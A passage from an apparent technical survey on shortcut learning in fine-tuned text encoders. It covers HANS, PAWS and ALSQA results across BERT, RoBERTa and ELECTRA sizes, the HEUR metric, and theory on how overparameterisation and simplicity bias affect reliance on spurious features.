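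BERT-base behaved much like that in the original experiment. It got 39% of the pairs right when the hypothesis rearranged a conjunction, as in "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but none when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object. Yet earlier research had found that the same encoder can match verbs to their subjects, which requires some knowledge of sentence structure. The encoder therefore seems to hold information that the fine-tuned classifier did not use. McCoy and colleagues attribute this largely to the training data, which contain too little evidence against the shortcut.

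### PAWS and ALSQA

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests the same shortcut in paraphrase detection, where a classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its examples were built from questions on the website Quora and sentences from Wikipedia. A program labelled each word by its part of speech and each name as a person, place or organisation. It then swapped words and names that had the same label, and used a language model to pick the most natural result. For example, it turned "Flights from New York to Florida" into "Flights from Florida to New York".

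Most swaps change the meaning, so Zhang and colleagues also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back to obtain more paraphrases with similar wording. Five people judged each pair, and the final data include only pairs on which at least four agreed.

Size comparisons use the Quora part of PAWS, which has 677 test pairs. About 80% of the pairs with identical words in the original Quora data are paraphrases, but most of those in PAWS are not. A BERT model fine-tuned on the original data scored over 90% on ordinary Quora pairs but 33% on PAWS, little better than calling every pair a paraphrase. Adding 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised the PAWS score to 85%, so BERT can learn to tell these pairs apart when its training data include such examples.

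Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, created ALSQA to test reading comprehension. They began with SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, some of which do not contain the answer. The shortcut here is to assume that a question has an answer if its words appear in the passage. They measured overlap as follows:

overlap = distinct words found in both texts ÷ distinct words in the shorter text

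Overlap in ALSQA is calculated from content words only, excluding names. Crowdworkers took questions with an overlap of at most 0.4 and reworded them to raise it above 0.85 without changing their meaning. One question is "What is at the south border with Arizona?", and its passage mentions Arizona, a border and the south but does not answer it. ALSQA's wording is more varied than that of HANS, but it has only 365 questions, about half of them unanswerable.

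### HANS accuracy as encoders grow

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned ten encoders on MNLI and tested them on HANS. They used two training programs, the standard one from Hugging Face and one they wrote themselves. The table gives average accuracy and standard deviation over repeated runs.

| Encoder | Parameters | HANS, standard program | HANS, own program | MNLI, own program |
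|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 50.0 ± 0 | 50.0 ± 0.02 | 67.4 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 million | 51.0 ± 0.04 | 52.3 ± 0.3 | 76.3 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 million | 50.4 ± 0.1 | 51.1 ± 0.3 | 78.4 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 51.0 ± 0.3 | 52.0 ± 0.4 | 80.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 54.0 ± 0.8 | 69.0 ± 4.0 | 84.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 72.0 ± 2.0 | 77.8 ± 2.4 | 86.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 73.1 ± 1.1 | 77.7 ± 1.7 | 87.5 |
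| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 80.0 ± 0.6 | 82.05 ± 1.0 | 90.0 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 66.6 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 2.2 | 84.2 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 million | 70.6 ± 2.9 | 70.5 ± 1.6 | 85.5 |

Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models of several sizes with their own program. Going from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, which is almost ten times larger, raised MNLI accuracy by 13 points but left HANS accuracy within about two points of chance. HANS accuracy then rose to 69% for BERT-base and 77.8% for BERT-large, so they concluded that size helps only beyond a threshold. But with the standard program, BERT-base scores just 54% on HANS, and the big improvement comes only with BERT-large. The threshold therefore depends on the fine-tuning as well as the encoder's size.

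Changing the training program raises BERT-base's score by 15 points, which is more than switching to BERT-large adds under the better program. Both programs used the same optimisation method and similar learning rates, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Other published scores for BERT-base range from 50.0% to 62.5%. Comparing a small encoder from one paper with a large one from another would be close to worthless on this test.

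Both ALBERT-base and ALBERT-large have fewer parameters than BERT-small but do far better on HANS. ALBERT's layers share their weights, so ALBERT-base has the same depth and width as BERT-base with fewer parameters. Under the better program, it scores almost the same as BERT-base on both MNLI and HANS, so depth and width may matter more here than the number of separate parameters. ALBERT-large gains only 1.3 points over ALBERT-base under that program, which is about one standard error.

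Pretraining can also make up for smaller size. RoBERTa-base matches BERT-large under both programs with just over a third of the parameters. Making RoBERTa larger still adds 4 points under one program and 7 under the other.

The benefit of a larger encoder also depends on how the classifier combines the two sentences. When Bhargava and colleagues encoded the premise and hypothesis separately and compared the resulting vectors, BERT-base scored 51.3% on HANS and 76.5% on MNLI, while BERT-large scored 52.5% and 78.7%. A larger encoder apparently helps little if its layers can't relate the words of one sentence to those of the other.

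### What HEUR measures

Bandel and colleagues measured reliance on overlap with a score called HEUR, short for "heuristic":

HEUR = accuracy where the shortcut works − accuracy where it fails

A higher HEUR means more reliance on the shortcut. They fine-tuned each encoder six times and reported medians after one and six epochs (passes through the training data). On the lexical-overlap part of HANS, RoBERTa-base after one epoch got 99.4% right where the shortcut works and 9.7% where it fails, so its HEUR is 89.7. RoBERTa-large got 99.8% and 81.4%, for a HEUR of 18.4. On ordinary MNLI examples, the two encoders were only 1.9 points apart.

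The table adds the mean of the two accuracies, which is the overall score because the test is balanced. The HEUR value in the last row is calculated from the two accuracies beside it, although Bandel and colleagues report 4.2.

| Encoder | Epochs | Shortcut works | Shortcut fails | HEUR | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 | 50.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 | 59.4 |
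| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 7.2 | 96.0 |

With longer training, BERT-base's HEUR falls from 93.7 to 18.5, which looks like a dramatic improvement. But its mean accuracy rises only from about 50% to 53%. The reason is that HEUR depends entirely on how often the classifier answers "entailment". Where the shortcut works, "entailment" is the right answer, and where the shortcut fails it is the wrong one. On a balanced test this gives

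percentage of "entailment" answers = (100 + HEUR) ÷ 2

BERT-base went from answering "entailment" 97% of the time to 59%, but it barely learned when that answer was correct. After six epochs it answered "entailment" for 62.0% of the pairs where this was correct and 56.5% of the pairs where it was not. For BERT-large the figures are 82.6% and 32.0%, and its mean accuracy rose from 59% to 75%. A classifier that chose between the two answers at random with equal probability would have a perfect HEUR of zero. A low HEUR therefore shows that a classifier no longer equates overlap with entailment, but mean accuracy is needed to tell whether it has learned to use sentence structure instead.

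The smaller BERTs show the same thing. After six epochs, HEUR (lower is better) is 28.4 for BERT-mini, 37.1 for BERT-medium and 94.9 for BERT-tiny, yet all three have mean accuracies between 49% and 53%. BERT-base is also in that range, and only BERT-large is clearly above it. Bhargava and colleagues found very similar results with the standard training program.

### Are larger encoders consistently better?

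Bandel and colleagues write that larger models do "consistently better" across tasks and models. Their main results include ten comparisons between a base and a large encoder. The large encoder has the better HEUR in all four comparisons on HANS and both on ALSQA, but in only two of the four on PAWS. The PAWS tests used RoBERTa and ELECTRA, an encoder pretrained to detect replaced words.

| Encoder | Epochs | HEUR, base | HEUR, large | Shortcut fails, base | Shortcut fails, large |
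|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1 | 84.4 | 76.0 | 9.3 | 19.0 |
| RoBERTa | 6 | 68.2 | 70.9 | 21.9 | 23.9 |
| ELECTRA | 1 | 71.8 | 74.5 | 17.5 | 23.9 |
| ELECTRA | 6 | 54.4 | 51.7 | 35.1 | 42.0 |

RoBERTa-large after six epochs and ELECTRA-large after one have a worse HEUR than their base versions, even though they are more accurate on pairs where the shortcut fails. Their HEUR is worse because they improved even more on pairs where the shortcut works, which is not really a weakness. With 677 test pairs, each HEUR value also has a sampling error of about three points, so a difference of 2.7 points in either direction is weak evidence of a real difference.

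"Consistently better" therefore holds for accuracy on the hard examples, where the large encoder is more accurate in all ten comparisons, but not for HEUR. Even the best result on PAWS is poor. ELECTRA-large classifies 56.6% of all pairs correctly after six epochs, while a classifier that labelled every pair a non-paraphrase would get 72%, because only 28% are paraphrases.

The effect of size is clearer on ALSQA. After one epoch, the small, base and large versions of ELECTRA all correctly classify about 90% of the answerable questions. On the unanswerable ones, where overlap is misleading, they score 31.4%, 53.7% and 71.4%. But their accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions also rises steeply, from 72.3% to 83.5% and 90.3%. Bandel and colleagues emphasise that ordinary test scores hide the benefit of size. That is true for HANS and PAWS, but here the ordinary scores show the benefit too. The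 gain on ALSQA may reflect better general reading comprehension as well as less use of overlap.

### The effect of longer fine-tuning

Longer training improves accuracy on HANS much more than on MNLI, the standard test. Between the first and sixth epochs, RoBERTa-base improves by 1.2 points on MNLI and by 33 points in mean accuracy on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. A developer who stopped training when the MNLI score levelled off would miss most of the HANS gain. Bhargava and colleagues also found that HANS accuracy needed longer fine-tuning than MNLI accuracy did.

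Training length also changes the apparent effect of size. RoBERTa-large leads RoBERTa-base by 36 points in mean accuracy after one epoch, but by only about 9 after six. Most of the initial lead arises because RoBERTa-base learns the same things more slowly. BERT-large's lead over BERT-base instead grows with training, from 9 points to 23. These results don't show whether BERT-base would eventually catch up if trained for longer.

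Longer training doesn't always help either. On ALSQA, ELECTRA-base's HEUR moves only from 37.1 to 35.9 between the first and sixth epochs, and ELECTRA-large's from 18.1 to 18.8. When Bandel and colleagues trained the encoders to mark the answer in the passage instead of just judging whether there was one, both sizes of RoBERTa ended up with a slightly worse HEUR. They suggest that some encoders stop relying on the shortcut during the first epoch, before the first measurement, and they did find a somewhat higher HEUR for ELECTRA-large halfway through that epoch.

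Some runs may never escape, however long they continue. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied copies of BERT-base that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. They blended the weights of two copies,

blended weights = α × weights of copy A + (1 − α) × weights of copy B

and measured the error on ordinary data as α went from 0 to 1. The copies fell into two clusters. Blends within a cluster worked well, while blends across clusters had higher error. On the Quora task, membership of a cluster predicted how well a copy did on PAWS. As training continued, copies near the edge of the shortcut cluster drifted towards the better one, but those at its centre moved further away from it.

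On MNLI, the copies that did better on the lexical-overlap part of HANS tended to do worse on the constituent part. Juneja and colleagues infer that one cluster of copies ignores sentence structure, while the other uses it but adopts a different shortcut. Bandel and colleagues tested only lexical overlap, so a model that did well in their tests could still do badly on another part of HANS. Juneja and colleagues did not compare model sizes, so it remains open whether larger encoders are less likely to end up relying on one of these shortcuts.

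### A possible source of the advantage

Tu and colleagues had traced success on HANS to rare counterexamples in the training data. Bandel and colleagues asked whether larger encoders handle rare material better even before fine-tuning. They took 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles and ranked them by the probability that a group of GPT-2 models assigned to them. They measured each encoder's perplexity on the most and least probable fifths. Perplexity is roughly the number of words among which a model's prediction is split, so lower is better.

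| Encoder | Probable sentences, base → large | Improbable sentences, base → large |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.5 → 2.4 | 11.2 → 9.5 |
| RoBERTa | 2.4 → 2.2 | 14.1 → 9.4 |

The larger encoders improve perplexity more on improbable sentences, by 15% and 33%, than on probable ones, by 4% and 8%. The difference is smaller for the logarithm of perplexity, which pretraining minimises. It improves by about 7% and 15% on improbable sentences and 4% and 10% on probable ones. The experiment also doesn't show that an encoder's skill with unusual Wikipedia sentences helps it learn from unusual MNLI pairs. Bandel and colleagues call this link speculation, which seems right.

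### When the text does not determine the answer

A careful reader can work out the correct answers in HANS, PAWS and ALSQA. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (McMilin, 2024) tested what models do when the text does not determine the answer. Encoders had to fill in the missing pronoun in sentences such as "In 1953, [MASK] was a teenager", which give no clue to the person's gender. The encoders tested included BERT and RoBERTa, which still gave female pronouns a higher probability for more recent dates and for countries that rank higher on an international index of gender equality.

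The models ranged from BERT-base to GPT-4. Over a thousandfold range, model size had relatively little effect on the strength of these associations. Additional training on instructions and human feedback, which only the generative models received, had a larger effect. The encoders were not fine-tuned, so the test measures associations from pretraining, whereas HANS measures a shortcut that the classifier learns from MNLI.

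A second experiment by McMilin suggests that size might help when a sentence determines the pronoun, as in "The doctor told the man that [MASK] would be at risk without the vaccination". The date should not matter in such sentences. Switching between an early and a late date changed the pronoun's probability by no more than half a percentage point in 60% of them with BERT-base and 76% with BERT-large, and in 78% with RoBERTa-base and 89% with RoBERTa-large. Size made almost no difference on sentences that leave the pronoun open. McMilin designed this experiment to detect ambiguous sentences, so it is only indirect evidence about size, but it fits the idea that a larger encoder makes better use of a core feature when one is present, without losing the spurious association.

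### Lexical shortcuts in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies confirm that encoders still use lexical shortcuts, but few compare sizes. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned only BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI. BERT scored 52.4% on HANS and RoBERTa 74.5%. The BERT score is well below the 69% that Bhargava and colleagues reached with their own program. One likely reason is that Ravuru and Srivastava updated the weights only once for every 1,024 examples, so their five epochs contain at most about 1,900 updates, compared with over 12,000 in a single epoch of Bandel and colleagues' experiments. RoBERTa also received more than twice as many updates as BERT in *UNMASK*, so the comparison between them is uneven.

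They also intervened on the input, which is more useful for testing the reliance claim. A language model rewrote sentence pairs to remove a suspected shortcut while preserving the correct label, and they checked whether the classifier's probability for the label associated with that shortcut fell by more than three percentage points. Of ten candidate shortcuts, BERT-base used nine and RoBERTa-base used six. RoBERTa ignored the patterns associated with contradiction, such as "never" in the hypothesis, but all three word-overlap patterns still affected it. An encoder can therefore do well on HANS and still use overlap to some extent.

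A human reviewer found that only 45 of 50 edits clearly kept the correct label. Because one edit often removes several patterns at once, the measured effect of each pattern is an upper limit. Resistance to one kind of shortcut is a poor guide to resistance to others. Ravuru and Srivastava also found that RoBERTa's advantage did not extend to a dataset of toxic comments, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 59.0% for BERT.

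Another lexical shortcut is to memorise which label usually goes with a particular word. *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser, 2026) tested for this in metaphor detection with a single RoBERTa encoder. The researchers removed 30 verbs from the fine-tuning data, then had the encoder classify each as literal or metaphorical in new sentences. The F1 score, which combines the share of metaphors found with the share of predicted metaphors that are correct, was 0.672 for these verbs and 0.817 for verbs seen in fine-tuning. Random guessing would give about 0.5. When the researchers hid the verb, the score on familiar verbs fell to about the level of the unfamiliar ones. The encoder evidently learned both a transferable cue from the context and facts about individual words. Nobody has repeated the test with a larger and a smaller encoder to see whether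 size changes how much they rely on each.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) includes two sizes of the same encoder, BERT-base and BERT-large. It trained small classifiers to recover a word's dictionary form from the vectors in each layer. In the last layer, the classifiers scored 0.63 on BERT-base and 0.68 on BERT-large, so the larger encoder retained slightly more information about which words were in its input. DeBERTaV3-large retained much less, with a score of 0.32. These scores measure what the vectors contain, which may differ from what a fine-tuned classifier uses.

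Shared words also mislead much larger models. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested vectors from the text generators Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and from two embedding models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, which had been adapted from text generators to represent whole passages. None of these is a BERT-type encoder. A model passed if it placed a sentence closer to a paraphrase than to a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. The embedding models were almost perfect when the misleading sentence named a different person or thing. They often failed when it changed only a colour, a size or who did what to whom, the kind of change HANS makes. Rizwan and colleagues did not isolate the effect of size, but their results show that billions of parameters are not enough to remove the influence of shared words.

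## Theory: when extra parameters increase or reduce reliance on shortcuts

In the word-overlap tests, larger encoders usually made fewer shortcut errors. Extra parameters can also increase these errors, because a large enough model can fit every training example without learning the core feature. It can use the shortcut for most examples and memorise the counterexamples. Sagawa and colleagues worked out conditions under which this happens. They call a model overparameterised when it is larger than necessary to reach zero training error.

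### The data and the training objective

Each example in their mathematical model has a label *y* and a spurious attribute *a*, both either +1 or −1. In bird photographs, *y* could stand for the type of bird and *a* for the background. The two agree in the majority of training examples and disagree in the counterexamples. The classifier sees three kinds of input:

- *x*_core = *y* + random noise with variance σ²_core
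- *x*_spu = *a* + random noise with variance σ²_spu
- *x*_noise = *N* random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance σ²_noise ÷ *N*

The *N* random numbers contain no information about the label, but together they identify the example. When *N* is large, the vectors of random numbers for any two examples are nearly perpendicular, so a classifier can change its score on one training example while barely changing its scores on the others. *N* therefore stands in for model size.

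The classifier is linear. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts the label from the sign of the total, *w*·*x*. Training minimises a reweighted loss:

reweighted loss = average over training examples of (1 ÷ *p*_g) × loss on the example

where *p*_g is the share of training examples in the example's group *g*. This makes all four combinations of label and attribute count equally. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land gets a weight of about 86.

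With *N* = 0 the classifier cannot memorise anything, and reweighting works well. Reweighting gives the two groups of counterexamples half of the weight in the loss. The shortcut is wrong on both groups, so a classifier that used only the shortcut would do no better than guessing. If σ²_core is 1, the core feature has the right sign 84% of the time, so it is the better choice.

With a large *N* the classifier can fit everything, and the group weights stop mattering, because a loss of zero is zero however one weights it. Many different settings of the weights now fit the data. Unregularised logistic regression, if trained for long enough, approaches the one with the smallest norm:

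minimise ‖*w*‖² = *w*²_core + *w*²_spu + ‖*w*_noise‖², subject to *y*(*w*·*x*) ≥ 1 for every training example

The margin, *y*(*w*·*x*), is positive when the prediction is right. The solution is called the max-margin classifier. Whether it uses the core feature or the shortcut depends on which can fit the data with smaller weights.

### What memorising costs

As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 training images have fingerprints that are exactly perpendicular to each other and have a squared length of 1. The shortcut and the core feature each equal +1 or −1 with no noise, but in some images the core feature points to the wrong label, perhaps because the bird is blurred.

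A classifier that gives the shortcut a weight of 1 has a margin of 1 on the matched images and −1 on the counterexamples. To raise a counterexample's margin from −1 to 1, it must add twice that image's fingerprint to *w*_noise (with the sign of the label), which adds 2² = 4 to the squared norm. The same calculation applies to a classifier that uses the core feature and memorises the blurred images:

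cost of using the shortcut = 1 + 4 × number of counterexamples

cost of using the core feature = 1 + 4 × number of images in which it misleads

| Images with a misleading core feature | Counterexamples | Cost, core feature | Cost, shortcut | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 50 | 641 | 201 | Shortcut |
| 160 | 250 | 641 | 1,001 | Core feature |
| 20 | 50 | 81 | 201 | Core feature |
| 0 | 50 | 1 | 201 | Core feature |

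Training favours whichever feature leaves fewer exceptions to memorise. More counterexamples add exceptions to the shortcut, and a less noisy core feature has fewer exceptions of its own. Slightly smaller weights in both solutions would not change which one training favours, and training may favour a mix of the two features over either alone.

Sagawa and colleagues proved the same relationship for noise that varies continuously. Let *n* be the number of training examples and *n*_min the number of counterexamples. Under the conditions of their theorem, with high probability,

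squared norm using the shortcut ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ *n*_min ÷ σ²_noise

squared norm using only the core feature ≥ γ₃ *n* ÷ σ²_noise

where γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ are constants. The first cost grows with the number of counterexamples and the second with the size of the whole training set, since a noisy core feature fails on a fixed share of all examples.

### The theorem

Let *n*_maj be the number of majority examples and *p*_maj = *n*_maj ÷ *n* their share. The theorem assumes that

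- *p*_maj ≥ 1 − 1/2001, so at most one example in 2,001 is a counterexample
- *n*_min ≥ 100
- σ²_core ≥ 1, so the core feature is noisy
- σ²_spu ≤ 1 ÷ (16 log(100 *n*_maj)), so the shortcut is very clean
- σ²_noise ≤ *n*_maj ÷ 600²

Then, for every *N* above some size *N*₀, the max-margin classifier has, with high probability, a worst-group error of at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. By contrast, a classifier with *N* = 0 that minimises the reweighted loss has a worst-group error below 1/4 when *p*_maj = 1 − 1/2001, σ²_core = 1, σ²_spu = 0 and the training set grows without limit.

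These conditions are extreme. The first two together require at least 200,000 majority examples, and at that size σ²_spu can be at most about 0.004. The theorem proves that extra parameters can do harm, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

Simulations showed the same effect under milder conditions. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority, a model too small to fit all the data had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%. The error levelled off at around 55% for very large models. The harm disappeared when Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups or replaced the shortcut with pure noise, and the largest models then did best. It also disappeared when the shortcut was noisier than the core feature.

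### The experiments on photographs

For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues passed each image through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. They multiplied its output by a random matrix, set negative values to zero, and trained a logistic regression on the resulting random features. They varied the model's size by changing the number of random features from 1 to 10,000. With 90 features, the worst-group error was 26.6% on test images and 17.7% on training images. Models large enough to fit all the training data had a worst-group test error of at least 42.4%.

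The second dataset was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to tell whether a person's hair is blonde, and gender was the shortcut because most of the blonde people are women. Here the researchers trained whole networks, ResNet-10s with widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group and 25.6% of its worst test group. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60% of the worst test group, blonde men. On both datasets, average test error fell as the models got larger.

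The result depends heavily on the training method, as the CelebA figures show:

| Training method | Model | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | Widest | 4.6% | over 50% |
| Reweighted loss | Narrowest | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Ordinary loss on balanced subset | Overparameterised | 11.1% | 15.1% |

With the ordinary loss, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Reweighting helped only the small models. Extra parameters therefore cancelled the benefit of reweighting rather than creating the reliance on shortcuts. The encoder comparisons in the earlier sections used ordinary fine-tuning, so this harmful trend does not directly apply to them.

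The balanced subset contained only 3.4% of the training images, with equal numbers from all four groups. Larger models trained on it had lower worst-group error, as the memorisation argument predicts, because a shortcut that fails on half the data leaves too many exceptions to memorise easily. This is good evidence for the argument, since balancing the groups changes the proportion of exceptions, on which the argument depends. Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights enough to stop the model fitting every example, also reduced the worst-group error of large reweighted models. Even so, the best CelebA model was still a small one.

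### Shortcuts when the core feature is perfect

In the last row of the worked example, the core feature always predicts the label correctly and is easily favoured over the shortcut. Yet real networks use backgrounds even when the object alone is enough to determine the label. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) gives two reasons.

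The first concerns norms again. A real core feature, such as the shape of an animal, is spread over many inputs, and fitting more images with it takes larger weights, presumably because a bigger sample contains more hard cases. Let *r* be the norm needed to fit the counterexamples with the core feature, divided by the norm needed to fit all the examples with it. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies

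1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w*_spu ≤ 1/*r* − 1

When counterexamples are scarce, *r* is small. At *r* = 0.04, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. As the groups approach equal size, *r* approaches 1 and the upper limit falls to zero. The classifier uses the shortcut on the majority and the core feature on the few remaining examples because this takes less effort.

The second reason is that training is slow to undo early reliance on the shortcut. At first, every example has about the same influence on the weights, so the majority pushes the classifier towards the shortcut. Later updates can undo this, but they shrink as the loss falls, and the shortcut's relative influence declines only in proportion to 1 ÷ log(training time). To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues copied the majority images in a balanced dataset until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies do not change the max-margin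 classifier, yet neural networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the shortcut.

A model can also rely on a shortcut when it has fewer parameters than training examples. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples. The core feature determined the label. The shortcut matched the label only 90% of the time, but its values were ten times as large. The model fitted all the training data. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the time when it didn't.

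A feature with larger values needs a smaller weight. In the worked example, using the core feature requires a squared weight norm of 1. Using a shortcut with values *B* times as large requires only 1/*B*², plus the squared norm needed to memorise *k* counterexamples. That addition is roughly 4*k*/*d* when the input has *d* dimensions of noise. If *k* is small enough relative to *d*, the total is below 1 and the model relies on the shortcut, even when *d* is smaller than the number of examples. Reliance on the shortcut therefore depends on whether the model can memorise the counterexamples with small weights, and the parameter count is only a rough guide to that.

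### Simplicity bias and availability

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns in preference to complex ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, describe an extreme form in which a network learns only the simplest feature that solves the task, even if a more complex one would be more robust. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) found this behaviour across several architectures when every feature predicted the label perfectly. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), however, found that when the simple feature predicted the label for only some subgroups, the networks kept using complex features for the others. This condition is closer to ordinary data, where shortcuts have exceptions.

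Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties that "simple" tends to run together. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the training label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. The colour of a large background is highly available, for example, whereas the shape of a small bird is less so. Some reliance on a shortcut can be statistically sensible if it adds information, so they measured only the excess:

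shortcut bias = the model's reliance on the shortcut − the reliance of the best possible classifier

In one experiment on synthetic data, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks relied too much on the shortcut, and deeper networks relied on it even more. Depth is therefore a second reason, besides memorisation, that a larger model could do worse. In images of a circle and a square, a ResNet-18 likewise relied on whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour was less predictive.

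Linear models showed little bias in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. The likely explanation is that the inputs contained only the two features, with no separate noise. A linear model therefore could not memorise the exceptions, so it had no easy way to fit the data perfectly while relying heavily on the shortcut.

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from maximising margins. Puli and colleagues proposed loss functions that push all margins towards the same value, and these reduced shortcut learning in several image and language tasks. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, showed for linear networks that a preference for the shortcut can survive such a change. They used a standard approximation for very wide networks, in which the remaining error along each pattern in the data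 shrinks as

error at time *t* = initial error × e^(−ηλ*t*)

where η is the learning rate and λ, the pattern's eigenvalue, measures how strongly the network responds to it. Patterns shared by large clusters of examples have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. If examples within a cluster vary enough, these patterns also retain more influence after training has finished.

More data may shift the balance. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels:

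total length = length of the rule + length of the corrections that the rule needs

If a core rule takes 500 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits of corrections per example, it gives the shorter total description once the dataset exceeds 5,000 examples. The norm argument of Sagawa and colleagues has no such threshold, because both quantities it compares grow in proportion to the dataset. The compression view applies when the core feature is complex but reliable, and the norm argument applies when it is noisy. More data does not always help even in the compression view, since Marty and colleagues also identify conditions in which a smaller dataset prevents a network from learning complex but unreliable cues.

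### Shifts under which extra parameters help

Other theorems describe cases where extra parameters do not increase error. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) studies covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same. Its model fits a linear rule to the outputs of a layer of random features, much like the Waterbirds classifier above. Once the model is large enough to fit the training data, adding random features never increases its error on the shifted data, although one component of the error can behave irregularly when the shift changes the overall scale of the inputs.

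They also derived an exact linear relationship between in-distribution and OOD error for unregularised models of different sizes, which offers a theoretical reason for the trend lines used to measure effective robustness. In their setting, extra parameters move a model along the line, not above it. A larger model can therefore satisfy the accuracy claim without changing the kind of feature it uses.

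*On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) considers a shift that adds a random displacement to each input, as when a model that predicts weight from height is used in a country where people are taller. A model that has fitted the random errors in its training labels can be nearly optimal on familiar data and still do badly after the shift, because the displacement makes the memorised errors affect its predictions. Adding hidden units reduces this damage by making the directions that store the errors closer to perpendicular. Averaging several separately trained models has a similar effect. The geometry that lets a large classifier memorise counterexamples easily therefore also limits how much memorised noise affects other predictions.

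*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also proves that overparameterised linear models can do well under covariate shift if the variation in the new inputs has a suitable structure.

The theorems in which extra parameters help contain no shortcut. Tripuraneni and colleagues draw the true rule at random, so in general every direction of the input affects the label. In the model of Hao and colleagues, the components of the input are independent, so an irrelevant one cannot stand in for a relevant one. The lack of a shortcut explains these results better than a fixed labelling rule does, because the rule is also fixed in the example of Puli and colleagues, where the core feature always determines the label but extra parameters do not help. Results with and without shortcuts describe different sources of error, and a real shift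 may involve both.

### Shortcuts under ordinary training

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed the case that matters most for fine-tuning, in which the data contain a shortcut and training does not reweight the groups. To measure reliance, they keep the spurious part of an input and replace its core part with one from an unrelated example, such as a truck pasted over the boat in a seaside photograph:

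*C* = covariance between the original label and the model's output on the altered input

If the model ignores the background, *C* is zero. A positive *C* means that the blue background still pushes the output towards "boat".

Ordinary linear regression with more examples than inputs has an expected *C* of zero when the true rule is linear. Ridge regression has a nonzero expected *C* because it adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. If the background nearly always matches the object, giving each a weight of 0.5 produces almost the same predictions as giving the object alone a weight of 1, but halves the penalty from λ to 0.5λ. Reliance on the shortcut is greater when it is strongly correlated with the core feature and when it is simple, which Bombari and Mondelli measure by how much of its variation lies in a few directions.

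Given enough data, the penalty that minimises in-distribution error lies in the range where *C* is positive and still rising. A developer who tunes the penalty on ordinary validation data will therefore tend to choose a model that uses the shortcut.

They then proved that a heavily overparameterised random-features model makes nearly the same predictions as linear ridge regression with the penalty

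effective λ = (2*d* ÷ μ₁²) × (μ̃² ÷ *n* + λ ÷ *p*)

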